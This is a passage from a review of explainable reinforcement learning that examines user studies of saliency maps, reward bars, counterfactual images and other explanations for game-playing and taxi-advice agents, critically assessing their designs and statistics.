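A more serious limitation is that this flaw was easy to spot on a saliency map. The hints had their own place on the screen and no role in the game, so a student only had to see that the bright spot was in the wrong place. Many flaws are harder to spot. In Pong, for example, the computer-controlled opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can learn to position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports this shortcut, which could fail against an opponent that moves differently. A map that highlighted the opponent's paddle would look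 reasonable to most viewers.

### Stories that fail when the game changes

Greydanus and colleagues also used their maps to work out the strategies of ordinary agents, without hints. Their Pong agent beat the computer opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent had memorised a precise series of moves that worked because the game was deterministic. But the agent has a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so the ball may have been dim because the agent could predict its position from earlier frames.

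In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue that researchers accept such stories too easily. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about agents, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the 46, including the one about Pong, came from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of those eight came with such evidence.

They object that a saliency map shows what happens when pixels change, while people explain agents in terms of objects and intentions. They propose changing the game itself and checking whether the map changes as it should if the explanation is right. To do this, they used Toybox, a set of Atari games rebuilt so that researchers can move objects and edit the score.

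In one test, Atrey and colleagues examined the best-known claim about Breakout agents, that they learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. They trained their own agent and found a frame in which the saliency map was bright around a gap in the wall. If the agent was aiming at the gap because it was a tunnel, the bright area should move with the gap. They mirrored the wall so the gap was on the other side, and then mirrored the ball and paddle too, which kept their positions relative to the gap. The bright pattern did not move with the gap in either case. They also slid the wall sideways in small steps. The tunnel's saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so the tunnel's brightness in the original frame depended heavily on its position.

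This refutes the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, but it doesn't show that the original map was wrong. An agent that always digs on the same side may have learned to respond to a gap only there, and may rarely have encountered a mirrored wall in training. If so, the map correctly showed what mattered in that frame, and the mistake was to generalise from it.

Another test used Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards changed in every case, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. With the blur method, the correlation between the change in reward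 and the change in saliency was between −0.10 and −0.02. The map therefore did not help predict how the agent would behave. But a similar reply is possible here, because the changes in reward also show that the agent did depend on the score, as the map had indicated.

The third test is harder to answer. Watching the maps gave Atrey and colleagues the impression that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to look out for nearby enemies. The blur maps gave this some support over 1,000 frames, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Someone watching the videos could therefore have noticed a real pattern but explained it incorrectly.

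Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring rather than explaining. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used them that way in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, with an agent that earned rewards for moving through a level of the game Sonic the Hedgehog. The blur method highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which suggested a flaw that nobody had planted, and further experiments confirmed it. An agent that saw only the scoreboard during training still reached the target reward on the training levels. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

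The students in the Breakout study had no way to run such experiments, and they saw only a case where the obvious reading of the map was correct. The study therefore can't show how often a map with a plausible but false reading would mislead people.

### Attention trajectories

Part of the problem is that people usually judge saliency maps by eye, from a few frames. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the maps into numbers that researchers can compare between agents. They label the pixels that belong to each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and add up the saliency within it. For a set of N frames, the score of an object o is

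h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₚ Sₚ(x),

where Sₚ(x) is the saliency of pixel p in frame x, and the inner sum covers only the pixels of that object. They call the resulting list of scores an attention profile. Repeating the measurement as the agent learns gives an attention trajectory. The team uses the same 50 frames each time, so a change in the profile must come from the network and not from the pictures. Their main results use relevance propagation, with a slightly more complicated formula.

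The Breakout comparison covered ten agents trained with each of four methods. All the agents' profiles shifted towards the ball and paddle early in training, before their scores improved noticeably. Later, bricks accounted for about 60% of the profile in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which estimate Q-values, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. Game scores would not have shown this difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points.

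Beylier and colleagues then tested whether the difference mattered by changing the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Profiles built with the blur method and with two gradient methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

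They traced part of the cause to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse during training. With smaller buffers, the bricks' share fell to about 25%, and DQN agents coped better with the change of colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

This approach answers much of Atrey and colleagues' objection, because it uses a measured difference between maps to predict behaviour, then tests the prediction. But someone must decide in advance which objects to count, and the profile can't easily represent relations such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. It can also leave out much of the map. In a version of Pong that the team built, the blur and gradient methods placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background.

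Beylier and colleagues did not test attention profiles on people. Four percentages may be easier to compare than two videos of moving heatmaps, but an average over 50 frames does not explain any single move.

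## A strategy game: saliency maps, reward bars and the workload of reading both

A bar chart of expected rewards shows what an agent expects to gain from an action, which a saliency map does not. Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University compared the two kinds of explanation in a study of 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a strategy game and saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The researchers measured how well participants understood the agent and the workload of reading the explanations.

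### Four quadrants, 14 decisions

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point it has to attack one object, which can be a fort, a town, a city or another tank. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The team built the game because commercial strategy games offer so many actions that viewers miss important events.

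The participants were students, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken a course in AI. About half studied engineering, and 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. At each decision point they first saw only the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. Then they saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. They therefore had to predict from what they had learned at earlier decisions, without seeing the current explanation. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each later one. At the end they described the agent's method and filled in the NASA-TLX.

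### Splitting a Q-value into bars

An ordinary Q-value combines everything the agent expects into one number. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports Q-values of 31, −28, −284 and −313 points for the four quadrants at the first decision point. The agent preferred its first choice to its second by 59 points, but these totals don't show why.

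Reward decomposition divides the reward into types and learns a separate Q-value for each. This agent had six types: damage to enemy forts, to friendly forts and to towns or cities, and the destruction of each. If Q_c(s, a) is the expected future reward of type c from taking action a in state s, then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where the sum runs over the six types. The agent takes the action with the highest total. The explanation shows the six parts as bars, side by side for every action.

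The agent learned the parts over 30,000 games with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. After each step, it updates every part by the rule

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α (R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)).

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, and a′ is the action it will take next. Q-learning would instead use the best action in the next state. If each reward type had its own best action, the six parts could be based on six different plans, and their sum would not be the value of any one plan. With the same a′ for all six, the sum is an ordinary Q-value. The bars show the numbers that the agent adds up to choose an action, whereas LIME fits a separate model.

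### Altering one unit at a time

The saliency maps in this experiment work on whole game objects instead of pixels. There are five kinds of map, for health, tanks, size, friend or enemy, and city or fort. To make a friend-or-enemy map, the program switches the side of one unit, leaves everything else unchanged and recalculates the Q-value. The saliency of unit u is

Δᵤ = |q′ᵤ − Q_c(s, a)|,

where q′ᵤ is the value after the change. For health, the program tries 30% more and 30% less and keeps the larger difference.

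Suppose the agent expects 60 points for damaging enemy forts, and making one fort friendly lowers this to 5. The fort's saliency is 55. It would also be 55 if the value had risen to 115, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. The program also divides each saliency score by the highest found for that reward type and kind of map across 16,855 games, so a white fort can represent hundreds of points on one map and only a few on another.

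Working with objects partly answers Atrey and colleagues' objection that people think in objects while saliency maps are based on pixels. It also produces up to 120 maps for a single decision, because four actions with six reward types make 24 bars and each bar has five maps. The groups saw very different amounts of this material.

| Group | People | Reward bars | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
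| Neither | 31 | none | none |
| Maps only | 31 | none | one row of 5 |
| Bars only | 32 | 24 | none |
| Both | 30 | 24 | four rows of 5 |

### What people wrote about the agent

Anderson and colleagues graded the final descriptions on four concepts worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large and healthy targets. They added a few points for finer observations and deducted a few for mistakes.

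The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points. The researchers then pooled the groups to test each format separately. People who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Neither format alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the combination was needed, but this goes further than the evidence. Bars alone may have worked nearly as well as both, and the paper reports no direct test between those two groups.

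The grading also favoured participants who saw the bars. The tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and the graders gave credit for "maximises its score" to anyone who wrote that the agent assigns scores to its options and decides by them. A participant could thus earn 25 points by describing the chart. Of the 62 people with bars, 36 mentioned this concept, compared with 10 of the 62 without. This difference alone puts people with bars about ten points ahead on average.

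People's discovery of a flaw in the agent is better evidence that the bars taught them something. The agent predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. At the first decision, its attack earned 121 points immediately, but it valued the attack at only 31, so it apparently predicted a loss of about 90 points later. These predictions came from training with SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while it learns, including random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units. The trained agent no longer made random moves, but its estimates still accounted for them.

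Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and consider it a kind of bug. Only eight participants noticed it. All eight were among the 62 who had seen the reward bars, but the other 54 in that group missed it. The saliency maps could hardly have revealed it, because they show how much an estimate changes but not whether the agent expects a gain or a loss.

The evidence that the maps have strengths of their own is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen maps. Since half of all participants had seen maps, a split of ten to five could easily be due to chance.

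### Predicting the next attack

Accuracy varied widely between decisions. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted the agent's action correctly. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

At decision points 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. Comments from point 6 illustrate how this could happen. One participant without explanations chose the right target simply because it was the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to consider the agent's own health, which units were enemies, and a preference for healthier enemies, and chose wrongly.

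Under the grading key for the descriptions, these two people would have scored in the opposite order. Participants earn 12.5 points for writing that the agent prefers healthy enemies and lose five for writing that it picks weak ones. The participant with both explanations had learned a rule that was right in general but failed in this case.

But three points out of 14 are weak evidence of overload. If the groups' order were random at every point, about one experiment in ten would show the same pattern three or more times. The original analysis found no significant differences in prediction between the groups. Koujalgi and colleagues later rescored the answers with partial credit, in case right-or-wrong marking had hidden an effect. At the first decision, for example, a person who picked the agent's second choice lost 59 points and a person who picked its third lost 315. The groups still didn't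 differ significantly, whether the researchers measured the loss in points (p = 0.87) or in ranks (p = 0.59).

The reward bars may have helped people understand how the agent treated enemy tanks. It ignored them unless there was no other enemy to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city, whereas most people expected it to defend the city. A careful reader of the bars could work out that none of the six reward types covers tanks. The two groups that saw the bars did better than the others at all three decisions involving an enemy tank, although their accuracy was low at two of them.

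Many people who had bars also reasoned with them, predicting the agent's action by imagining what its next explanation would look like. Those with bars alone did this for 3.5 of the 14 decisions on average and those with both bars and maps for 3.3, compared with 1.0 for those with maps alone. In the group with both, 91% of the imagined explanations were about bars only, so these participants may have spent time on the maps without getting much use from them.

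### The cost of reading both

People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported higher mental demand than people who saw only maps. The difference was about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.54, p = 0.007). Some of the extra demand may have come from reading maps and bars together. The comparison left out the group without explanations because the researchers wanted to measure the demands of the explanations, not those of the game.

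Anderson and colleagues tested whether showing maps and bars together raised ratings of time pressure by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if people rated time pressure at 8 without explanations, 10 with maps and 11 with bars, maps would add 2 and bars 3, so the expected rating with both would be 13. The actual ratings with both were significantly higher than the expected ratings calculated this way (p = 0.015). That p-value is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

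The recorded times are consistent with this. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the group with both explanations took longer than the sum of the parts at every decision point. That group also ran out of time on 17 decisions (about 4%), compared with 10 (less than 1%) for the other three groups combined.

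But the group with both explanations could look at four rows of maps, while the group with maps alone had a single row for the action the agent took. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this uncontrolled difference. Their sums for time and time pressure account for only one row of maps, so anyone with both explanations who read a second row would exceed the sum even if combining maps and bars took no extra effort. Eye tracking could have shown how many rows people read, but the team didn't use it. A group with bars and a single row of maps would have separated the effect of combining two formats from the effect of having more to read.

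The fixed time limit also makes the ratings harder to interpret. People with both explanations had to say which map and which bar mattered most, while the groups with one format answered only one of these questions. Pressure probably rises steeply near a deadline, so the ratings could exceed the sum for that reason alone. The limit is a weaker objection to the recorded times, since it can only shorten them.

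### Is more explanation always more work?

Other experiments suggest that the amount of explanation matters less than whether people can use it for their task. Koujalgi and colleagues gave 86 people various combinations of three charts about an agent that plays a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. One chart showed the agent's scores for the squares over time, another showed them on the board, and a third sorted them from best to worst. On the first of four predictions, people with the second and third charts together chose significantly worse squares than the other groups (p = 0.04). People with all three charts did not have this trouble, so simple overload can't explain the result. This was the only significant difference in the study, and it may be due to chance.

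*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* found that reward bars were helpful without saliency maps. The participants, 127 for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man, had to work out which rewards each agent valued most. In both games, people who saw still images with bars answered more accurately than people who saw videos without them. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a difference that was hard to see in its driving. For these two rewards, 44% or 55% of answers were right with bars and 18% or 26% without, depending on how the researchers had selected the scenes.

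The task favoured the reward bars, as Septon and colleagues recognise, because a bar's height nearly gives the answer. Their displays also had fewer bars than the strategy game's 24, with 15 per scene in the driving game and four in Pac-Man. The bars improved people's answers but barely changed how confident or satisfied they felt.

Explanations can even reduce the workload. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people why an agent had failed to make coffee in a simulated world where the researchers had moved, removed or blocked objects. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to act correctly. The researchers report that these extra pictures lowered cognitive load, measured with the NASA-TLX, probably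 because people could spot a missing object by comparing two pictures. Participants in the strategy game had no such direct way to answer their question.

The format of an explanation may matter little when the content is equally useful. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared three formats on a task with Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Among 213 people, overall NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly between formats (p = 0.89). Mental demand fell after the explanations appeared, for example from 64.1 to 59.4 with written rules and from 66.0 to 59.6 with a visual format. Practice may account for part of this drop, since the ratings without explanations came first. The system was not a game-playing agent, so the result applies to the strategy game only by analogy.

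The Oregon State team turned its attention from the explanations to how people use them. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues write that participants had needed to invent a method for studying the agent while also trying to understand it. The team adapted the after-action review, a US Army procedure, into a fixed series of questions about what should happen, what did happen and why. In a later experiment with a different agent, everyone saw the same explanations, but people who followed the procedure reported more problems (an average of 13.2, compared with 6.3 without it), and a larger share of their reports were correct. Such guidance may reduce the extraneous load of deciding where to look, although the experiment measured success at finding flaws, not workload.

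### Text and speech from a cooking partner

A person who acts alongside an agent has less time to read explanations than one who watches it move by move. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied this situation in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook and serve soup together. One part of the agent's policy chooses among 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and another part carries out the chosen one. The explanations were short messages naming the current subtask. They were local, but unlike a saliency map, they didn't show which parts of the situation had led to the choice.

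Of the 38 participants, 14 received no messages, 14 read them at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same messages from a speech synthesiser. Messages came at most once every six seconds, and the text stayed on screen for four seconds. Each person played four rounds of 80 seconds and filled in the NASA-TLX after each one. Fernandes and Sardinha expected speech to be less work, because players could keep their eyes on the kitchen.

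The ratings didn't support this. On a scale from 1 to 7, mental demand averaged 3.1 with text and 3.2 with speech (p = 0.97), and effort averaged 3.7 with text and 3.2 with speech (p = 0.35). Neither difference was significant. But with only 24 people in the two groups, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of more than one standard deviation.

The comparison is also weakened because several people in the text group said they noticed the messages only in later rounds, one of them only in the last. For part of the experiment, they were therefore rating the workload of playing without an explanation. Unread text adds no workload and teaches nothing, so a low rating can't show that a format is easy to use unless the researchers also check that people used it.

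The messages did not significantly affect the game scores, which averaged 125 points without them and 114 with them. Scores rose from round to round by 9.3 points with messages and 4.6 without, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.09). Nearly all the participants were experienced players, who may have worked out the agent's habits without help. The study did not test how well people understood the agent.

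People who heard the agent's messages spoken rated their bond with it at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the text group and 4.7 in the group without messages (p = 0.003). Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that people took the spoken messages as promises. The agent reconsidered its subtask at every time step, so it often dropped one it had just announced. One participant in the text group noticed this and began to watch what the agent did instead of relying on its messages.

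## Pac-Man: saliency maps added to summaries of an agent's play

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people short videos of agents playing Pac-Man. They tested whether people understood the agents better when the videos showed well-chosen moments of play, and when saliency maps were added. The choice of moments had a large effect on understanding, while the maps made no significant difference.

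### Choosing the moments

The selection method was HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced both. The basic algorithm treats a state as important if the agent's own estimates imply that a wrong move there would be costly:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. The program lets the agent play, keeps the five most important states, and shows each one with the moves just before and after it. Important states often resemble each other, so a summary could show nearly the same scene five times. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

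Amir and Amir asked people which of two Pac-Man agents should play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when one agent was far better than the other, apparently because the better agent took more risks early in the game. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS for the two agents hardest to tell apart.

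Huber and colleagues had to change the formula. Their version of Pac-Man has nine actions, some of them redundant, since "up-left" often does the same as "left". Agents may ignore some actions entirely, which leaves those Q-values arbitrarily low. The team therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a).

However, the new formula can give a dangerous state a low importance when two actions lead to the same escape. Suppose a ghost is approaching from the right, and moving left, up-left and right are worth 9, 8.9 and 1. The original formula gives this state an importance of 8, but the new one gives it only 0.1.

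Viewers still have to find the pattern in the clips themselves, however well a program picks them. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write a description of the agent's behaviour from text records of 50 episodes. People preferred these descriptions to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified agents at least as well from them as from the videos. The agents moved through simple grid worlds, which are easier to describe in words than an Atari screen.

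### Tracing relevance back to the screen

The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to the Q-value of the chosen action. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but variants of the method divide it differently among the neurons. One standard way to divide it is the z⁺ rule:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ ] Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and the plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. Each input gets a share of Rₖ in proportion to its contribution. Under the argmax rule, the input with the largest contribution gets everything:

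Rⱼ = Σ Rₖ, summed over those k for which aⱼwⱼₖ is the largest of all contributions to k.

The table works through an example with three input neurons and two neurons in the next layer, which have relevances of 10 and 6.

| Input | Contribution to neuron 1 (relevance 10) | Contribution to neuron 2 (relevance 6) | Relevance, z⁺ rule | Relevance, argmax rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 10 |
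| B | 2 | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 |

Both columns of relevance add up to 16. The z⁺ rule rates A and B equally, while the argmax rule rates A well above B and drops C. On a Pac-Man screen, the z⁺ rule highlighted a huge area, and the argmax rule highlighted mainly the area around Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues used the argmax rule between the network's convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, and the z⁺ rule elsewhere.

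The argmax maps are easier to read partly because they leave out real influences, such as C's contribution to neuron 2. The team's checks also showed that the maps reflect the network's last layers poorly and hardly depend on which action they are meant to explain.

### Four kinds of video

The researchers trained three agents with different rewards. The regular agent earned the game's normal points. The power pill agent earned points only for power pills, the large pellets that turn the ghosts blue and make them edible for a while. The fear-ghosts agent earned normal points but lost 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

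Each participant saw only one kind of video. The clips showed states either chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or drawn at random from the agent's play, with or without a green saliency map. The journal article calls the random draws "likelihood-based" because they mostly show what the agent usually encounters, while the preprint, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, calls them random. Every summary had five clips, and a black mask hid the game score.

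The participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, first played Pac-Man and passed a quiz on the rules. Those who would see saliency maps also passed a quiz about them. Participants then described each agent's strategy and chose, from six objects, up to three that mattered most to that strategy. They gained a point for each correct object and lost half a point or a full point for each wrong one. In the other task, they saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

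| Video | People | Object score | Correct choices of agent (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | 33 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Random states with maps | 34 | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| Chosen states | 33 | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| Chosen states with maps | 33 | 2.55 | 2.13 |

Huber and colleagues excluded five people from the first task and eleven from the second who had not watched the videos properly. They used Mann-Whitney tests, which compare the ranks of the scores in two groups. Choosing the states improved the object score both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also improved the choice of agent, but the improvement was significant only without maps (p = 0.014 without maps, p = 0.18 with them).

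None of the nine tests of the maps was significant, though two came close. With random states, people with maps chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062). With chosen states, people with maps described the agents' strategies better, scoring 2.13 on average compared with 1.50 (p = 0.088). Chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.1 in nine tests.

There is similar evidence that the maps did harm. When the summaries showed random states, the object score was half as high with maps as without. The published p-value of 0.965 does not reflect this because the test was one-sided and could detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

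With about 33 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the maps may have had a smaller benefit that went undetected. Even the better descriptions are weak evidence of a benefit, because the improvement came mainly from people noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. This was correct for all three agents, so a participant could earn a point for it three times without learning how the agents differed.

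### Why the maps added so little

One possible reason is that the maps were moving. The agent made a new decision every four frames, and the video ran at 30 frames per second, so the viewer had to follow 7.5 new maps per second as well as the game. One participant complained that the green area was hard to see. Septon and colleagues therefore used still images in their later study of reward bars, and the bars did help people. But they also changed the kind of explanation, so we can't tell from their result how much the movement mattered. The students in the Breakout study also saw moving maps and still found the hint pixels, although those pixels stayed in one place.

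The participants also had little practice in reading saliency maps. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information, but it had not yet learned what was important. Most participants in the main study didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. People who had taken an AI course or did AI research chose the better agent more often with maps. Out of three choices, they averaged 2.25 correct with maps on random states and 2.5 with maps on chosen states, compared with 1.6 with chosen states alone. Each average comes from only four or five people, so the difference would need to be tested in a larger study.

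A third explanation is that the maps had little to add to well-chosen clips. Someone who watches an agent chase blue ghosts can guess its goal without a saliency map. The choices between agents fit this explanation, since maps seemed to help only with random states. The object scores don't fit it, because people who saw random states had the most left to learn, yet they did worse with maps.

A better explanation for the object scores is that the maps lacked the information people needed to answer correctly. All three agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man, whatever their goal, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that their maps did not help people tell the goals apart. Slower videos or better training would not have solved this. Because the agents barely differed in what they relied on, the study is also a poor test of whether saliency maps can reveal such differences.

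### Counterfactual images

The Augsburg group then tried counterfactual images, a different kind of local explanation that shows how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. Suppose an agent takes a detour to a pill, and the counterfactual image shows that it would go straight there if a nearby ghost were gone. A viewer can conclude that the agent is avoiding the ghost and has not overlooked the shorter path.

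Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, generated such images with StarGAN, a system that translates images from one category to another. They sorted game screens by the action the agent chose and treated each action as a category. A generator network G learned to redraw a screen s, on which the agent takes action a, as a screen for a different action a′. A second network judged whether the result looked like a real screen and which action it belonged to. To discourage unnecessary changes, the training also penalised the difference between the original screen and a version translated to a′ and back:

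L = E ‖ s − G(G(s, a′), a) ‖₁,

which is the average of the absolute pixel differences, added up over the screen.

The agent provides the labels for this training but is not used to check the images. When the researchers gave the finished images to the three Pac-Man agents, the agents took the intended action in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method. If the images in the user study were typical, the agent would not have taken the intended action in about half of them.

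Counterfactual images made with a new method helped people identify which objects mattered most to Pac-Man agents. Participants saw five still images of each agent's play, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with the agent's action written above. For two of the three groups, a slider under each image faded it into a counterfactual one, made with an older method for one group and the new method for the other. Participants picked up to two objects that they thought mattered most to each agent. They earned a point if they picked its main object and no other, though picking Pac-Man as well was allowed. The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. The new method's scores were significantly higher than those without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and those with the older method (p = 0.038).

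These averages cover 30, 28 and 23 people. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group but excluded some, for example for never looking at the counterfactuals. Nobody could be excluded for that reason from the group that was given no counterfactuals, so the people left in the other two groups may have been more careful than average. This can't explain the whole gain, because even if all seven people excluded from the new method's group had scored zero, its average would still have been about 1.27.

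Although the counterfactuals improved participants' understanding of the agents, they made no significant difference when participants had to choose which agent would score more points and which would survive longer. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while an agent that hunted blue ghosts survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect the agent that survives longer to score more. Correcting that mistake takes knowledge of the game, which the counterfactual images did not provide.

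### Comparing scores between studies

*GANterfactual-RL* reports that people reached 50% of the maximum score for understanding with its counterfactual images, compared with 37% in the earlier saliency study and 60% with reward bars in an earlier study by Septon and colleagues. The 50% appears to be a mistake, since 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. More importantly, the three studies used different tests.

| | Saliency maps | Counterfactual images | Reward bars |
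|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 37% | 50% (55% from the average) | 60% |
| Display | video | still images with a slider | still images with bars |
| Question | which objects matter most (up to three) | which objects matter most (up to two) | which of two rewards the agent prefers, if either |
| Expected score from guessing | below zero for the power pill agent | about 10% | about 33% |

The estimates for guessing assume that people pick at random among the permitted answers, and that in the saliency study they pick a single object. Someone guessing this way would do much better on the reward-bar test than on the other two. The agents also differed between the studies, and some goals are easier to recognise than others.

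Comparing each explanation with the control group in its own study is more informative. Counterfactual images raised the score from 27% to 55%, whereas adding saliency maps to well-chosen states raised the object score only from 2.50 to 2.55. This favours counterfactual images, although a direct comparison would have to use the same agents and questions for both explanations. Participants who saw reward bars also did better than their control groups, but reward bars require an agent built to learn each type of reward separately, while counterfactual images can be added to an agent that is already trained.

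The counterfactual images did not make people more satisfied. The tests were again one-sided, and after the understanding task, the p-value for higher satisfaction than in the group without counterfactuals was 0.996. A p-value this high suggests that people were less satisfied, even though they understood the agents better. With the older method, satisfaction was significantly lower, at 3.20 out of 5 compared with 3.77. Some participants complained about visual artefacts in the images. Huber and colleagues also suspect that interpreting the images took extra mental effort, but they did not measure workload with a questionnaire, and the groups spent similar amounts of time on the tasks.

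## Taxi advice: LIME's maps against a shorter explanation

A driver advised by an agent has to decide at every step whether to follow the advice. Schleibaum and colleagues developed ADESSE, an explanation method for this situation, and compared it with LIME in a study of 28 people playing a taxi game. They suspected that LIME produces too many maps for a driver to take in. People preferred ADESSE and chose their moves faster with it. But the two explanations differed in content as well as length, so the study doesn't show that the number of maps was the problem.

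### A forecast and a policy

The agent has two parts. The first is a neural network that forecasts how many pick-up requests each cell of the city will have in the next ten minutes. Of the 20 inputs it takes for each cell, seven describe the cell: its two coordinates, its requests now and 10, 20 and 30 minutes ago, and its number of points of interest. The other 13, such as the hour, the temperature and whether it is a public holiday, are the same for the whole city. The team trained and validated the network on 186 million yellow taxi trips in New York. On test data, its forecasts were off by 1.26 trips per cell on average.

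The second part is the policy, which the team trained with a variant of Q-learning. It receives the forecast as part of its state. On test data, it averaged 6.85 points per step.

For the baseline, Schleibaum and colleagues treated both parts as one black box and used LIME to score how much the original inputs influenced the advice. This produced five saliency maps per step. One, for example, shows how much the current requests in each cell influenced the advice. The policy depends directly on the forecast, but none of the maps can show the forecast's influence because the forecast is inside the black box.

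The team also considered SHAP as the baseline but rejected it because it took more than two minutes per explanation for most of their models. They did use SHAP inside ADESSE, but only to explain the forecast for a few cells at a time, which is a much smaller problem.

### One heatmap with arrows

ADESSE explains the two parts of the agent separately, with a short list, a heatmap and arrows.

The list names the inputs that contributed most to the forecast for one cell, for example the top six. Players could open it for several labelled cells: the taxi's current position, the advised next position, and the positions the policy would lead to after that. The list explains why the agent forecasts passengers in a cell, but not why it advises going there.

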